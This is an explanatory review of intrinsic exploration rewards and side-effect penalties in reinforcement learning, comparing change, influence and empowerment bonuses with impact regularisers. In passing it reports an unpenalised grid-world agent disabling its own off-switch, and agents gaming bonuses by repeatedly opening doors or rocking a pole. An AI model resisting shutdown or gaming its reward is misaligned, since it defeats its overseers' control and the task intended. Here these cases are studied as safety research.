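The choice of object matters more for behaviour. Empowerment usually covers everything the agent senses, including its own body. A robot arm in empty space can move its gripper in many directions, so its empowerment is high even far from the block, where CAI computed for the block is zero.

Empowerment can also be measured over n steps, by replacing the single action with a sequence of n actions and S′ with the state that follows the last one. If the actions have certain effects, n-step empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps. An agent that can move in four directions on an open grid has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of one-step empowerment. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, the agent could also stay put, so computing five-step empowerment meant considering 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences.

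The action probabilities in the formula are used to score a state, not to describe how the agent will act. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures a person's empowerment in the presence of a robot, calls the maximising probabilities "a device for scoring the state". But an agent that seeks highly empowered states may well change its surroundings to create them. Salge, Glackin and Polani showed this in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), using a three-dimensional world of blocks resembling Minecraft. Their agent had no task and valued only the number of places it could reach. It rearranged the blocks, and agents with different bodies left noticeably different structures.

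### Rewarding the object's movement along with the agent's

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, proposed a similar reward called MUSIC. It replaces the action with the agent's own state:

r = I(S_agent ; S_surroundings)

For a robot arm, the reward is the mutual information between the positions of the gripper and the object. A network estimates it from how the two positions vary together along a trajectory. With this reward alone, the arm learned to pick up an object. With a simpler reward for bringing the gripper close to the object, the arm approached the object but hardly touched it.

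Zhao and colleagues prove that their measure equals the mutual information between the action and the surroundings if each action corresponds to exactly one agent state. This condition rarely holds for a moving arm, whose position also depends on where it was before.

The two rewards differ most when the gripper holds an object still. CAI is high because the agent could move the object at any moment. In the trajectory that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the MUSIC reward was nearly zero while the gripper held the cube still and highest when it lifted the cube quickly. MUSIC is therefore more like a change bonus, but it rewards change only when the agent and the object change together.

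### Influence over other agents

An influence bonus can also apply to what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agent k by

c_k = Σ_j D_KL( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) )

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's actions given the action that agent k took. The second averages these probabilities over the actions k might have taken, weighted by k's policy. The reward is the divergence between the two distributions for a single action, whereas CAI averages the divergence over all actions. The reward therefore depends on what k did, but its average over many steps is again a mutual information.

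In two simulated games where agents share a limited supply of apples, groups with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more apples than groups without it. In one game, the agent with the reward learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements when there was an apple they could not see.

Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might also influence others in ways that don't help them. They consider this less likely when the influence goes through a separate message channel, because a listener trained only on its own task reward can ignore useless messages.

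In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), each agent seeks empowerment, meaning control over its own future states, and the other agents count as a source of interference.

### Effects that pass through other objects

CAI covers only direct effects within one step. *ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cook a meatball. While the robot holds a pot with the meatball inside, it influences both. When it puts the pot on the stove so that the meatball can cook, it loses this influence. An influence bonus therefore discourages an action that the task requires.

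ELDEN looks for dependencies between all pairs of entities, including pairs of objects. It trains several networks to predict the next state and calculates how much each prediction would change if one entity's current state were slightly different. The bonus is the amount by which the networks' estimates of these dependencies differ. Once their estimates of the stove's effect on the meatball converge, the bonus for that interaction falls, so the agent has a reason to look for others.

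Hu and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated environments that required long chains of steps, such as thawing food or washing a car. The agents could use ready-made actions such as going to an object or picking it up. ELDEN was the only method that learned the whole task in three of the environments, though one of its three training runs failed in each of two of them. It had no significant advantage in the thawing task, where the chain of steps was simpler.

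The CAI baseline in these tests rewarded the agent for the number of entities its action could affect, whereas the original method by Seitzer and colleagues rewarded the strength of its influence over one chosen object. The comparison is still fair evidence about indirect effects, since both versions measure influence only one step ahead.

ELDEN's success seems to come more from what it rewards than from how it detects dependencies. In the kitchen task, Hu and colleagues replaced its detector with one based on conditional mutual information, the quantity behind CAI, and the agent still learned to cook the meatball. The replacement even had slightly better F1 scores in all three environments where they measured detection, but it multiplied the computation required by the number of entities.

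Longer-horizon empowerment could in principle include the stove, but it is hard to estimate and not designed for exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment where maximising an empowerment objective does not yield the most informative experience.

### What the designer has to supply

CAI can measure influence over an entity only after someone has divided the state into entities. A simulator provides the positions of the gripper and the block as separate numbers, and CAIMAN's real robot got such positions from motion capture. A camera image isn't divided this way, and Seitzer and colleagues describe learning the division automatically as an open problem.

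They also assume that the agent observes the full state. Suppose a warning light comes on just before a door opens, and the agent has learned to step back when it sees the light. If the state given to the influence model leaves out the light, stepping back will be correlated with the door opening in the data. The model could then wrongly predict that the agent's actions affect the door. Even with full observation, the neural networks sometimes failed to learn how actions affect objects.

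The designer also chooses the object. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for this choice by learning from data which parts of the state and which actions affect the extrinsic reward. It then adds an empowerment term that favours the actions that matter most, and reports better results than earlier methods across 39 simulated tasks. But the approach needs experience with varying rewards, which an agent in a sparse-reward task may not have at first.

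If the designer selects the block, the agent gets no bonus for influencing a vase beside it. The bonus also gives the agent no reason to avoid the vase, because it is the same whether or not the arm knocks the vase over while reaching for the block.

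## Why paying for change helps when rewards are sparse, and when it does not

In most tasks where change and influence bonuses have done well, the agent must change something to succeed. It has to open a door, pick up a key or grasp a block, and random behaviour rarely completes the whole sequence of steps needed. A bonus for those actions shortens the search. This is the most obvious explanation for RIDE's results in rows of closed rooms and CAI's on a robot arm.

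The bonus may also help because it arrives at nearly every step, need not fade during training, and can use features that leave out noise. RIDE divides its bonus by an episodic count, which may also account for much of the benefit.

### Doors, keys and messages

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) reports a MiniHack experiment that bears on the first explanation. Each MiniHack observation includes a line of text, such as "The door opens!" The agent received a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the current message had appeared over all of training. Every episode had a new map. Over five seeds, agents averaged a near-perfect 0.99 in a maze of six rooms and 0.97 in KeyRoom, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a small room. When the bonus counted the agent's positions instead of messages, agents scored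 0.00 in the maze and did not solve KeyRoom.

In these tasks, the message bonus rewards many of the same events as a change bonus, although it does not measure a distance between states. Its success supports the idea that rewarding the agent for affecting doors and keys can be enough when using them is a step toward the goal.

The E3B paper by Henaff and colleagues includes mazes where the doors start open, so walking from room to room produces no message. NovelD failed completely on these mazes when it counted only messages, but solved them easily when it counted positions. Rewarding object interactions therefore helps little when no object blocks the agent's way.

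A change bonus can also fail when the agent can easily produce effects that don't help with the task. MiniHack's skill tasks, such as finding a wand and using it, normally allow 78 actions, many of which only produce a message. For example, attacking when there is no enemy produces "You attack thin air." Agents with a bonus for new messages learned to work through such actions. E3B agents behaved similarly, probably because the messages help the inverse model identify the action, so the embedding encodes them. No method solved these tasks until the researchers removed the unnecessary actions. A change bonus using the same embedding would have the same weakness, since the embedding would change while the state of the game did not.

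### Frequent rewards are not enough

An exploration bonus gives the learning algorithm something to work with at nearly every step. But experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues show that a frequent reward does not help unless it rewards the right behaviour. In their MysteryPath task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it needs to remember which squares were safe. These are the success rates for agents with one type of memory network, RetNet, averaged over ten seeds:

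| Extrinsic reward | No bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Success, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Success, plus 0.1 for progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Success, minus a small cost for steps off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The researchers made the second reward as frequent as the third, but the second lowered the success rate while the third raised it greatly. E3B helped in the second case because it rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar squares. In the third case, the extrinsic reward already guided the agent, and E3B lowered success for four of the five types of memory network. NovelD, which rewards only first visits within an episode, mostly did no harm in that case.

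In the last row, the penalty for each step off the path was only 1/128. The best policy was the same as before, but every type of agent stopped exploring and never succeeded. Adding either bonus made the agents with memory explore again.

The benefit also depended on the agent's memory. When agents were rewarded only for success, E3B raised the success rate by 0.40 for RetNet, but by only 0.03 for LSTM and 0.04 for GRU, which are older designs. An agent with no memory did worse with the bonus than without it.

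E3B and NovelD reward novelty rather than change, so these figures apply to RIDE only by analogy. But agents receive a change bonus just as often, and there is no reason to expect frequent bonuses to help when the changes they reward are unrelated to the task.

### Bonuses that start afresh in every episode

RIDE's bonus does not fade over training, and Henaff and colleagues (2023) showed why this matters when the layout changes. They compared two bonuses based on the agent's position in the six-room maze, where touching a wall ends the episode. The global bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that position over all of training. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 after that.

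| Number of different maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With a single map, the agent uses up the global bonus in one area, moves on to the next and eventually finds the goal. With many maps, the goal may be at a position where the agent already used up the bonus on earlier maps, so the agent has little reason to go there. An episodic bonus resets every episode, which makes every position worth visiting again.

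This can account for much of RIDE's advantage over Count, RND and ICM in new mazes, and it doesn't require rewarding the agent for changing its environment. The episodic bonus in the table has no distance term.

Resetting the bonus every episode is a disadvantage when the agent needs to try different things in different episodes. Suppose only one of M corridors leads to the reward, and an episode is just long enough to explore one. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus, so an agent that has settled on one has no reason to switch, and its chance of having chosen the right one is 1/M. A global bonus eventually runs out in that corridor, so the agent tries another. In a MiniHack task with a fixed map and several dead ends, the global bonus scored 0.96, while the episodic bonus averaged 0.10 and varied widely between seeds. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, which also has a fixed layout, RND (a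 global bonus) did well and E3B (an episodic bonus) did poorly.

Multiplying the global and episodic position bonuses gave 0.83 in the maze with unlimited maps and 0.91 in the task with dead ends. Multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's also greatly improved the median score over 16 MiniHack tasks. Adding the bonuses instead did not, probably because the global bonus shrinks during training until the episodic one dominates the sum. A change bonus that restarts every episode could also be multiplied by a global bonus.

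### How much of the work the count does

Raileanu and Rocktäschel had already found that RIDE failed in a 12-room maze without its episodic count, though it could still solve easier ones. Henaff and colleagues repeated this test in the E3B paper with RIDE and two other methods, NovelD and AGAC. NovelD rewards moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one. AGAC rewards the agent for acting differently from a second policy that learns to imitate it. All three methods multiply their main term by an episodic count or add one to it.

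Without the count, all three either failed to learn the MiniGrid tasks or, like RIDE on ObstructedMaze2Dlh, learned them much more slowly. The main terms of these methods have little in common, so the count is probably essential to all three because it stops the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly in one place.

The count does not explain everything, because Raileanu and Rocktäschel's version with a count and no distance solved none of their tasks. This seems to conflict with the score of 0.87 for episodic position counts in MiniHack, but the two experiments counted different things. RIDE's count treats each complete observation as a separate state, whereas the later experiment counted only the agent's position. RIDE's 1/√N formula also still gives a bonus of 0.71 for a second visit, while the later experiment's first-visit rule gives none. Henaff and colleagues also tried the square-root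 formula in their 2023 study, and it performed worse.

RIDE failed on some MiniHack tasks even with a position count, including a ten-room maze. NovelD with position counts performed very well on the navigation tasks as a group, which included a ten-room maze with open doors. The mazes were not identical, but RIDE's distance term evidently did not make up for its other shortcomings.

Changes to the environment can also make places the agent has already visited count as new. When NovelD counted images of the whole map, it solved a six-room maze with open doors but failed when the doors started closed. Once the agent opens a door, every position it has already visited produces a new image, so the agent gets the bonus for walking through the same places again. With five doors, each position can produce up to 32 images. RIDE's count has the same problem if it covers the full map, which may also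 help explain its poor results in some of the full-map tests by Campero and colleagues.

The most likely explanation for these results is that RIDE's count keeps the agent moving, while its distance term helps determine which new states earn more reward. Choosing what to count can achieve much of the distance term's effect.

### Screening out noise

The remaining explanation is controllable features. The evidence for them is good, but it can't be separated from the evidence for episodic bonuses. The E3B paper tested agents without extrinsic reward in Habitat, a simulator built from 3D scans of real buildings. In buildings they had not seen before, E3B agents revealed significantly more of the floor area than agents with ICM, RND or NovelD.

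ICM also learns its features with an inverse dynamics model, so those features were not enough by themselves. E3B needed its bonus to be episodic too. On MiniHack, it did significantly worse when the bonus covered all of training, and also when it used random features. Inverse dynamics features leave out what the agent can't affect, but they don't leave out useless effects, such as the messages that did nothing in the game.

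### Comparisons with other bonuses

Later comparisons mostly omit change bonuses. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), for example, tested four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid: state counts, ICM, a reward for random behaviour, and DIAYN, which rewards the agent for learning skills that an observer could tell apart. Counting worked best when the agent received the usual grid of symbols, but it did much worse with colour images, mainly because the code then had to decide which images represented the same state. Switching to images reduced the performance of the reward for random behaviour less. DIAYN did not help exploration, partly because skills can be easy to tell apart without covering much of the maze.

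Kayal and colleagues also cite a study of Atari games by Taiga and colleagues, which suggested that pseudo-counts, RND and ICM were no better than taking an occasional random action. Bonuses that work well on a few hard games may therefore help little elsewhere.

The largest comparison, by Keller and colleagues, covers 24 objectives but not RIDE, C-BET or CAI. Nine reward curiosity, four reward variety in the states the agent visits, and eleven reward empowerment or distinguishable skills. One environment was Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. The agents saw only images and explored for 5 million steps with an intrinsic reward alone, while a world model learned to predict the results of their actions.

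The researchers then trained a policy for the game's own (extrinsic) reward inside the world model, without further play. With the best objective, the policy scored 51% as much as an agent trained on the extrinsic reward. Many of the objectives based on variety, skills or empowerment were no better than random exploration. After another 500,000 steps of play with the extrinsic reward, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9.

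An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score. The Never Give Up agent had used 5.5 million, including 5 million steps of exploration. Exploring first therefore saves steps overall only if the same world model is reused for several tasks.

Keller and colleagues suspect that the skill and empowerment objectives do badly with images because their estimates of mutual information become unreliable. The four versions of empowerment in the study also measure control only one step ahead, and over the agent's whole representation of the state. Two of them do not search for the most informative action probabilities. The results are therefore a reason for caution about computing empowerment from images, but they provide little evidence about CAI when a simulator supplies the position of a chosen object.

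Inverse-model features did not always help in this comparison. Averaged over nine settings, a simple curiosity reward that used the world model's own representation improved scores by 17.7%, while ICM improved them by 12.8%. A good world model may already provide most of what an inverse model would add. Henaff and colleagues found in 2023 that Never Give Up's episodic bonus worked poorly in MiniHack, where the agents learned the task and explored at the same time.

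In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, the game that Craftax reimplements, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. They also trained three kinds of agent, with 13 runs of each. Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure.

The human players who unlocked more of the game's achievements also had higher entropy (more varied states) and higher empowerment (more control), but not higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is because a player can gain information by trying many actions that have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so they propose rewarding entropy early in exploration and empowerment later.

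This is modest support for influence bonuses. The study added up empowerment over all states and assumed that untried actions gave little control. A player's total empowerment therefore tends to grow with experience, whatever the player is trying to do. None of the agents was trained with empowerment as a reward, so the study does not show that such a reward would improve exploration.

### An alarm and a display

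Control can even lead an agent away from useful information. Viteri and colleagues prove this with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays blank.
- Play keeps the display running but does not reveal the answer. The agent's buttons set a digit on the display to 0 or 1, next to a colour that changes at random.

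After that, the agent alternately observes the display and whether the alarm is ringing. It knows from the beginning how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

In play mode, the digit shows which of two options the agent chose, which gives one bit of empowerment. When the next observation concerns the alarm, empowerment is zero because the agent can't affect the alarm, so play mode averages half a bit per step. In inspection mode, empowerment is always zero. If the agent chooses inspection with probability s, its long-run average empowerment is (1 − s)/2, which is highest at s = 0. Every policy that maximises empowerment therefore skips the inspection. This remains true when empowerment covers longer sequences of actions, and when later rewards count for less.

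An agent that skips the inspection may never learn the answer, because an alarm that has been silent for 1,000 steps might still ring at the next one. An agent that inspects loses no information by doing so. It observes the alarm just as often, and it could imitate the display by choosing digits and tossing a coin for the colours.

Other rewards share this flaw with empowerment. Viteri and colleagues prove that a count-based bonus also favours skipping the inspection if the agent collects the bonus for at least 64 steps, as do two rewards for observations that are hard to predict. A pure change bonus would also favour skipping it, because an agent in play mode can make almost every observation differ from the one before by keeping the digit at 1, while in inspection mode the observation can change at most three times.

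For CAI, the result would depend on the chosen object. Rewarding influence over the display favours play, but rewarding influence over the alarm favours neither mode, because that influence is zero in both.

The example concerns the best policy for each reward, not what a learning algorithm would find, and it includes no extrinsic reward. It still shows that being able to affect something and learning something new are different aims, even in a very simple environment.

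### Opening and shutting the same door

Adding a bonus to the extrinsic reward can change which policy is best. A result by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, which Malegaonkar and colleagues discuss, identifies the bonuses that are guaranteed not to do this. They have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. This is called potential-based shaping.

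We first consider γ = 1, with a potential of 0 when a door is shut and 1 when it is open. Opening the door earns 1 and shutting it earns −1, for a total of 0. Any route that returns to its starting point also totals 0, so the agent can't gain reward by going in circles. A change bonus rewards the distance in both directions, so opening and shutting the door earns 1 + 1 = 2, which no choice of potential can produce.

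The conclusion also holds when γ is below 1. If the agent waits and nothing changes, the change bonus is 0. A potential would then have to satisfy γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so Φ(s) = 0 for every state where waiting is possible. If the agent can wait whether the door is open or shut, both states have a potential of 0, and opening the door would also have to earn 0. But the change bonus for opening it is positive.

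A bonus for change can alter the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent can either reach a goal worth 1 in 20 steps, which ends the episode, or stay at a door and move it forever. Each movement of the door has a distance of 1, so it earns a bonus of ω, the bonus weight. Ignoring any bonus on the way, going to the goal is worth about 0.83 and staying at the door is worth 100ω, so the agent does better at the door if ω is above about 0.008. Dividing the bonus by the square root of RIDE's episodic count reduces the door's value to about 22ω and raises the threshold to about 0.037, which makes the problem less likely but does not remove it.

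The lack of a guarantee does not mean that the best policy will change in every task, as the mazes that RIDE solved illustrate.

### What bonuses do to behaviour in practice

Researchers usually report how much reward an agent collects but not how it behaves. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) looked at both. They trained agents in five MiniGrid environments with three intrinsic rewards, none of which is a change bonus: a count-based bonus, ICM and a reward for random behaviour. They did ten runs of each, and also tested each reward with a correction called GRM, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

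To compare behaviour, they recorded how often each agent visited each square. Their measure is 0 if two agents spend their time in the same places and 2 if they never visit the same square. In four environments, agents with ordinary bonuses differed from agents without a bonus by 0.27 to 0.99, averaging 0.59. The average for corrected bonuses was almost the same, 0.60, so much of the difference probably comes from the course of training and not from the bonus changing which policy is best.

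The bonuses sometimes made agents perform worse. In FourRooms, where the goal's location is random, agents with an uncorrected bonus collected less reward on average than agents without one. Some kept searching rooms they should have left.

In other environments the bonuses helped. One task required the agent to open a red door and then a blue one. Without a bonus, two of the ten runs failed to learn it, while all ten succeeded with either the count-based bonus or ICM. In the largest environment with a key and a locked door, only agents with the count-based bonus learned the task, in four runs without the correction and six with it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also found cases where agents with a bonus learned a more direct route than agents without one.

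### Tasks that require stillness

A change bonus conflicts most directly with tasks where the agent should keep something still, such as balancing a pole. If the extrinsic reward is 1 for each step the pole stays within certain limits, an agent gets 1 per step for holding it still. If the agent instead rocks the pole within those limits, moving the embedding by 0.5 each step, a change bonus with weight ω = 0.1 raises its reward to 1.05. Because the extrinsic reward is the same in both cases, rocking gets more total reward at any positive ω. An episodic count does little to prevent this, because the pole's exact angle and speed rarely recur.

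An influence bonus need not have this problem, because an agent that is holding the pole steady could still push it either way.

Balancing tasks often reward every step, in which case the agent has little need for an exploration bonus. The conflict between the bonus and the task is harder to avoid when the reward is sparse and the task requires both movement and stillness, such as carrying a full glass to a table and leaving it there. A change bonus could help the agent learn to pick up the glass, but it would also reward the agent for moving the glass after it reached the table.

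## Why these bonuses conflict with penalties for side effects

A change bonus rewards an agent for breaking a vase on its way to a goal, provided the embedding registers the vase. Researchers who study side effects have tried the opposite, reducing an agent's reward when it changes things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such a penalty as an intrinsic pseudo-reward. It enters the total reward as an exploration bonus does, but with a minus sign.

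*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock over the vase. The designer could penalize that, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such accident in advance may not be feasible. A general penalty for changing the environment would cover them all. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that may reflect what people want.

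Change bonuses rest instead on the expectation that an agent that changes things is more likely to make progress than one that acts at random. Both expectations can be right. In an ordinary house, an agent may need to open three doors to reach its goal, while nearly everything else it could change is better left alone.

### What a penalty compares the world with

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals. In the notation used here, it is

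r = r_extrinsic − λ · d(s′, b)

where s′ is the state the agent has reached, b is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and λ is the weight of the penalty. There are three common baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the episode began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

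A baseline need not be a good outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging performance.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in grid worlds small enough for an agent to learn a separate value for every action in every state. They scored each agent from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, using a measure that the agent never saw. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, the two main penalties lowered the score to 0, because the agent removed the sushi to stop the person from eating it. The other two baselines brought the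 score close to 1.

The inaction baseline failed in a second world, where a vase moves along the belt and breaks at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. With several of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact.

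The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because it compares each action with inaction only once, but its simplest form misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the baseline then includes its breaking. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing for some time after both the action and inaction, then compare the results.

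### Three deviation measures

The simplest deviation measure is a distance between states, such as the number of grid cells that differ. It doesn't distinguish between a box the agent has moved and one it has wedged permanently into a corner.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures lost options instead. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of the average of γ_r^N

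where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. If γ_r is 1, this is the chance of getting from x to y at all. The deviation is then

d_RR(s′, b) = average over all states y of max( R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0 )

so the agent loses reward for every state that has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline.

One test of relative reachability used a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. An agent with a cruder penalty, which measured only how hard it was to return to the baseline, scored 0. It could not restore the exact original arrangement after either push, so both routes carried the maximum penalty and it took the shorter one. Relative reachability gave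 near-optimal scores, because it gives a larger penalty for the corner push, which rules out many more states.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave their agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. A later version of their formula is

r = r_extrinsic − λ · average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

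Here, Q_i(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the correct goal that the designers failed to write down.

In 2019 Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in five grid worlds, and it avoided the undesired behaviour in all of them. An agent without the penalty failed in three, where it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. Their formula divided the penalty by the total return available from doing nothing. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary reward, so with this scaling the goal was worth 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 never went there, because that value was negative.

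Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. The researchers recorded how much it disturbed green cells, which had no effect on its points. They compared AUP, using a single auxiliary reward, with a penalty for the distance from the starting state:

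| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Reward with AUP, relative to no penalty | Starting-state distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |
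| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The distance penalty therefore protected the green cells well where little else moved, and failed where the world kept changing.

These results also show that a side-effect penalty need not slow learning. In the first task, the agent with no penalty took about 2 million steps to converge. The AUP agent spent 1.1 million steps preparing its auxiliary reward and then needed about 1.4 million more to catch up. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards the task. But when they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

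### When the bonus and the penalty cancel

With a change bonus of weight ω and a side-effect penalty of weight λ, the total reward is

r = r_extrinsic + ω · d(s′, s) − λ · d(s′, b)

where s is the state before the action. Suppose both terms use the same distance d, for example because they share an embedding, and nothing in the world moves unless the agent moves it. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, b is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. In a still world that is simply s, so the two distances are equal and the reward becomes

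r = r_extrinsic + (ω − λ) · d(s′, s)

A bonus of weight 0.10 with a penalty of weight 0.04 is the same as a bonus of 0.06 with no penalty. If the weights are swapped, the result is a penalty of 0.06 and no bonus. If they are equal, the two cancel and the agent is left with only a sparse extrinsic reward.

In a hypothetical room, an agent can open a door or break a vase. If each action changes the state by a distance of 1, the agent receives ω − λ for either, where ω weights the bonus and λ weights the penalty. No choice of weights can reward opening the door while penalizing breaking the vase. If breaking the vase changed the state by 2 instead, its reward or penalty would be twice as large as that for opening the door. The weights determine whether the agent seeks or avoids change, but they contain no information about which changes are harmful.

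That information has to come from the extrinsic reward or from a different measure. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the extrinsic reward in their example of an agent that has to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small gain from a shorter route does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This helps only after the agent has made an omelette. Until then, in a sparse-reward task, breaking eggs and breaking vases both earn an extrinsic reward of 0, and researchers add exploration bonuses for this period.

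During that period, an agent with λ above ω does best by staying still. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties for how an agent carries out its task, calls this the "inaction trap". When training used the penalty without any reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero with every random seed, while every version without a penalty kept making progress. Malegaonkar and colleagues' small penalty for steps off the invisible path had a similar effect, but a novelty bonus reversed it for agents with memory. A bonus can therefore usefully counteract a penalty, but a change bonus that uses the same distance measure as the penalty weakens it equally for every change.

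Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem with λ even without a bonus. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the steps are too large, they can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage. In the still room, with no extrinsic reward yet, λ has no useful range, because the incentive reverses for all changes at once when λ passes ω.

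*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP and adjusts λ while the agent is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Better tuning could limit how often vases break, but if the bonus and the penalty use the same distance measure, it would also have to discourage opening doors.

The cancellation comes from a more general weakness of penalties that measure only the size of a change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller gets a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might release a lot of harmless oxygen and another a little poison. The poison gets the smaller penalty, and changing λ only affects whether the plant runs at all.

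### Path length against displacement

If the baseline b is the starting state, it no longer equals s after the agent's first change. The bonus then depends on how much the state changes at each step, while the penalty depends on how far the state is from where it started.

Suppose the agent opens and shuts the door for 100 steps. It changes the state every time, so it earns 100ω in bonuses. The door is open after half of the steps, so the penalties total 50λ. With ω = 0.06 and λ = 0.10, the agent gains 6 and loses 5, for a net reward of 1, even though the penalty has the larger weight. If it instead breaks the vase on the first step and then waits, it earns 0.06 once and loses 0.10 at each of the 100 steps, for a total of about −9.9.

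The combination therefore favours changes that the agent soon reverses over changes that last. That protects the vase, but it also discourages opening the door and leaving it open, which incurs exactly the same penalty as breaking the vase. The gain from playing with the door depends on the bonus having no visit count. If the bonus is divided by the square root of RIDE's episodic count, the bonuses over the 100 steps total only about 25ω, or 1.5, and the agent gets more reward by leaving the door alone.

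### A lamp that flickers by itself

The room might also contain a lamp that switches on or off by itself at every step. If the agent leaves it alone, the state changes by 1 and the agent receives a bonus of ω. There is no penalty, because the lamp would also have switched if the agent had done nothing. If the agent holds the switch in place, the lamp's state doesn't change, so the agent receives no bonus and a penalty of λ for departing from what would have happened. Leaving the lamp alone is better by ω + λ, because both terms favour not interfering and their weights add instead of cancelling.

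The same would hold for the sushi on its belt. A starting-state penalty, by contrast, would give the agent a reason to stop the lamp or remove the sushi, and the change bonus would then discourage that interference.

The bonus and the penalty can also both favour a harmful action. The inaction baseline led Krakovna and colleagues' agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. A change bonus would have added to that incentive, since moving the vase and breaking it are both changes. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty applies to steering away from that crash but not to the crash itself. If the crash also changes the state more than safe driving would, the bonus favours it too.

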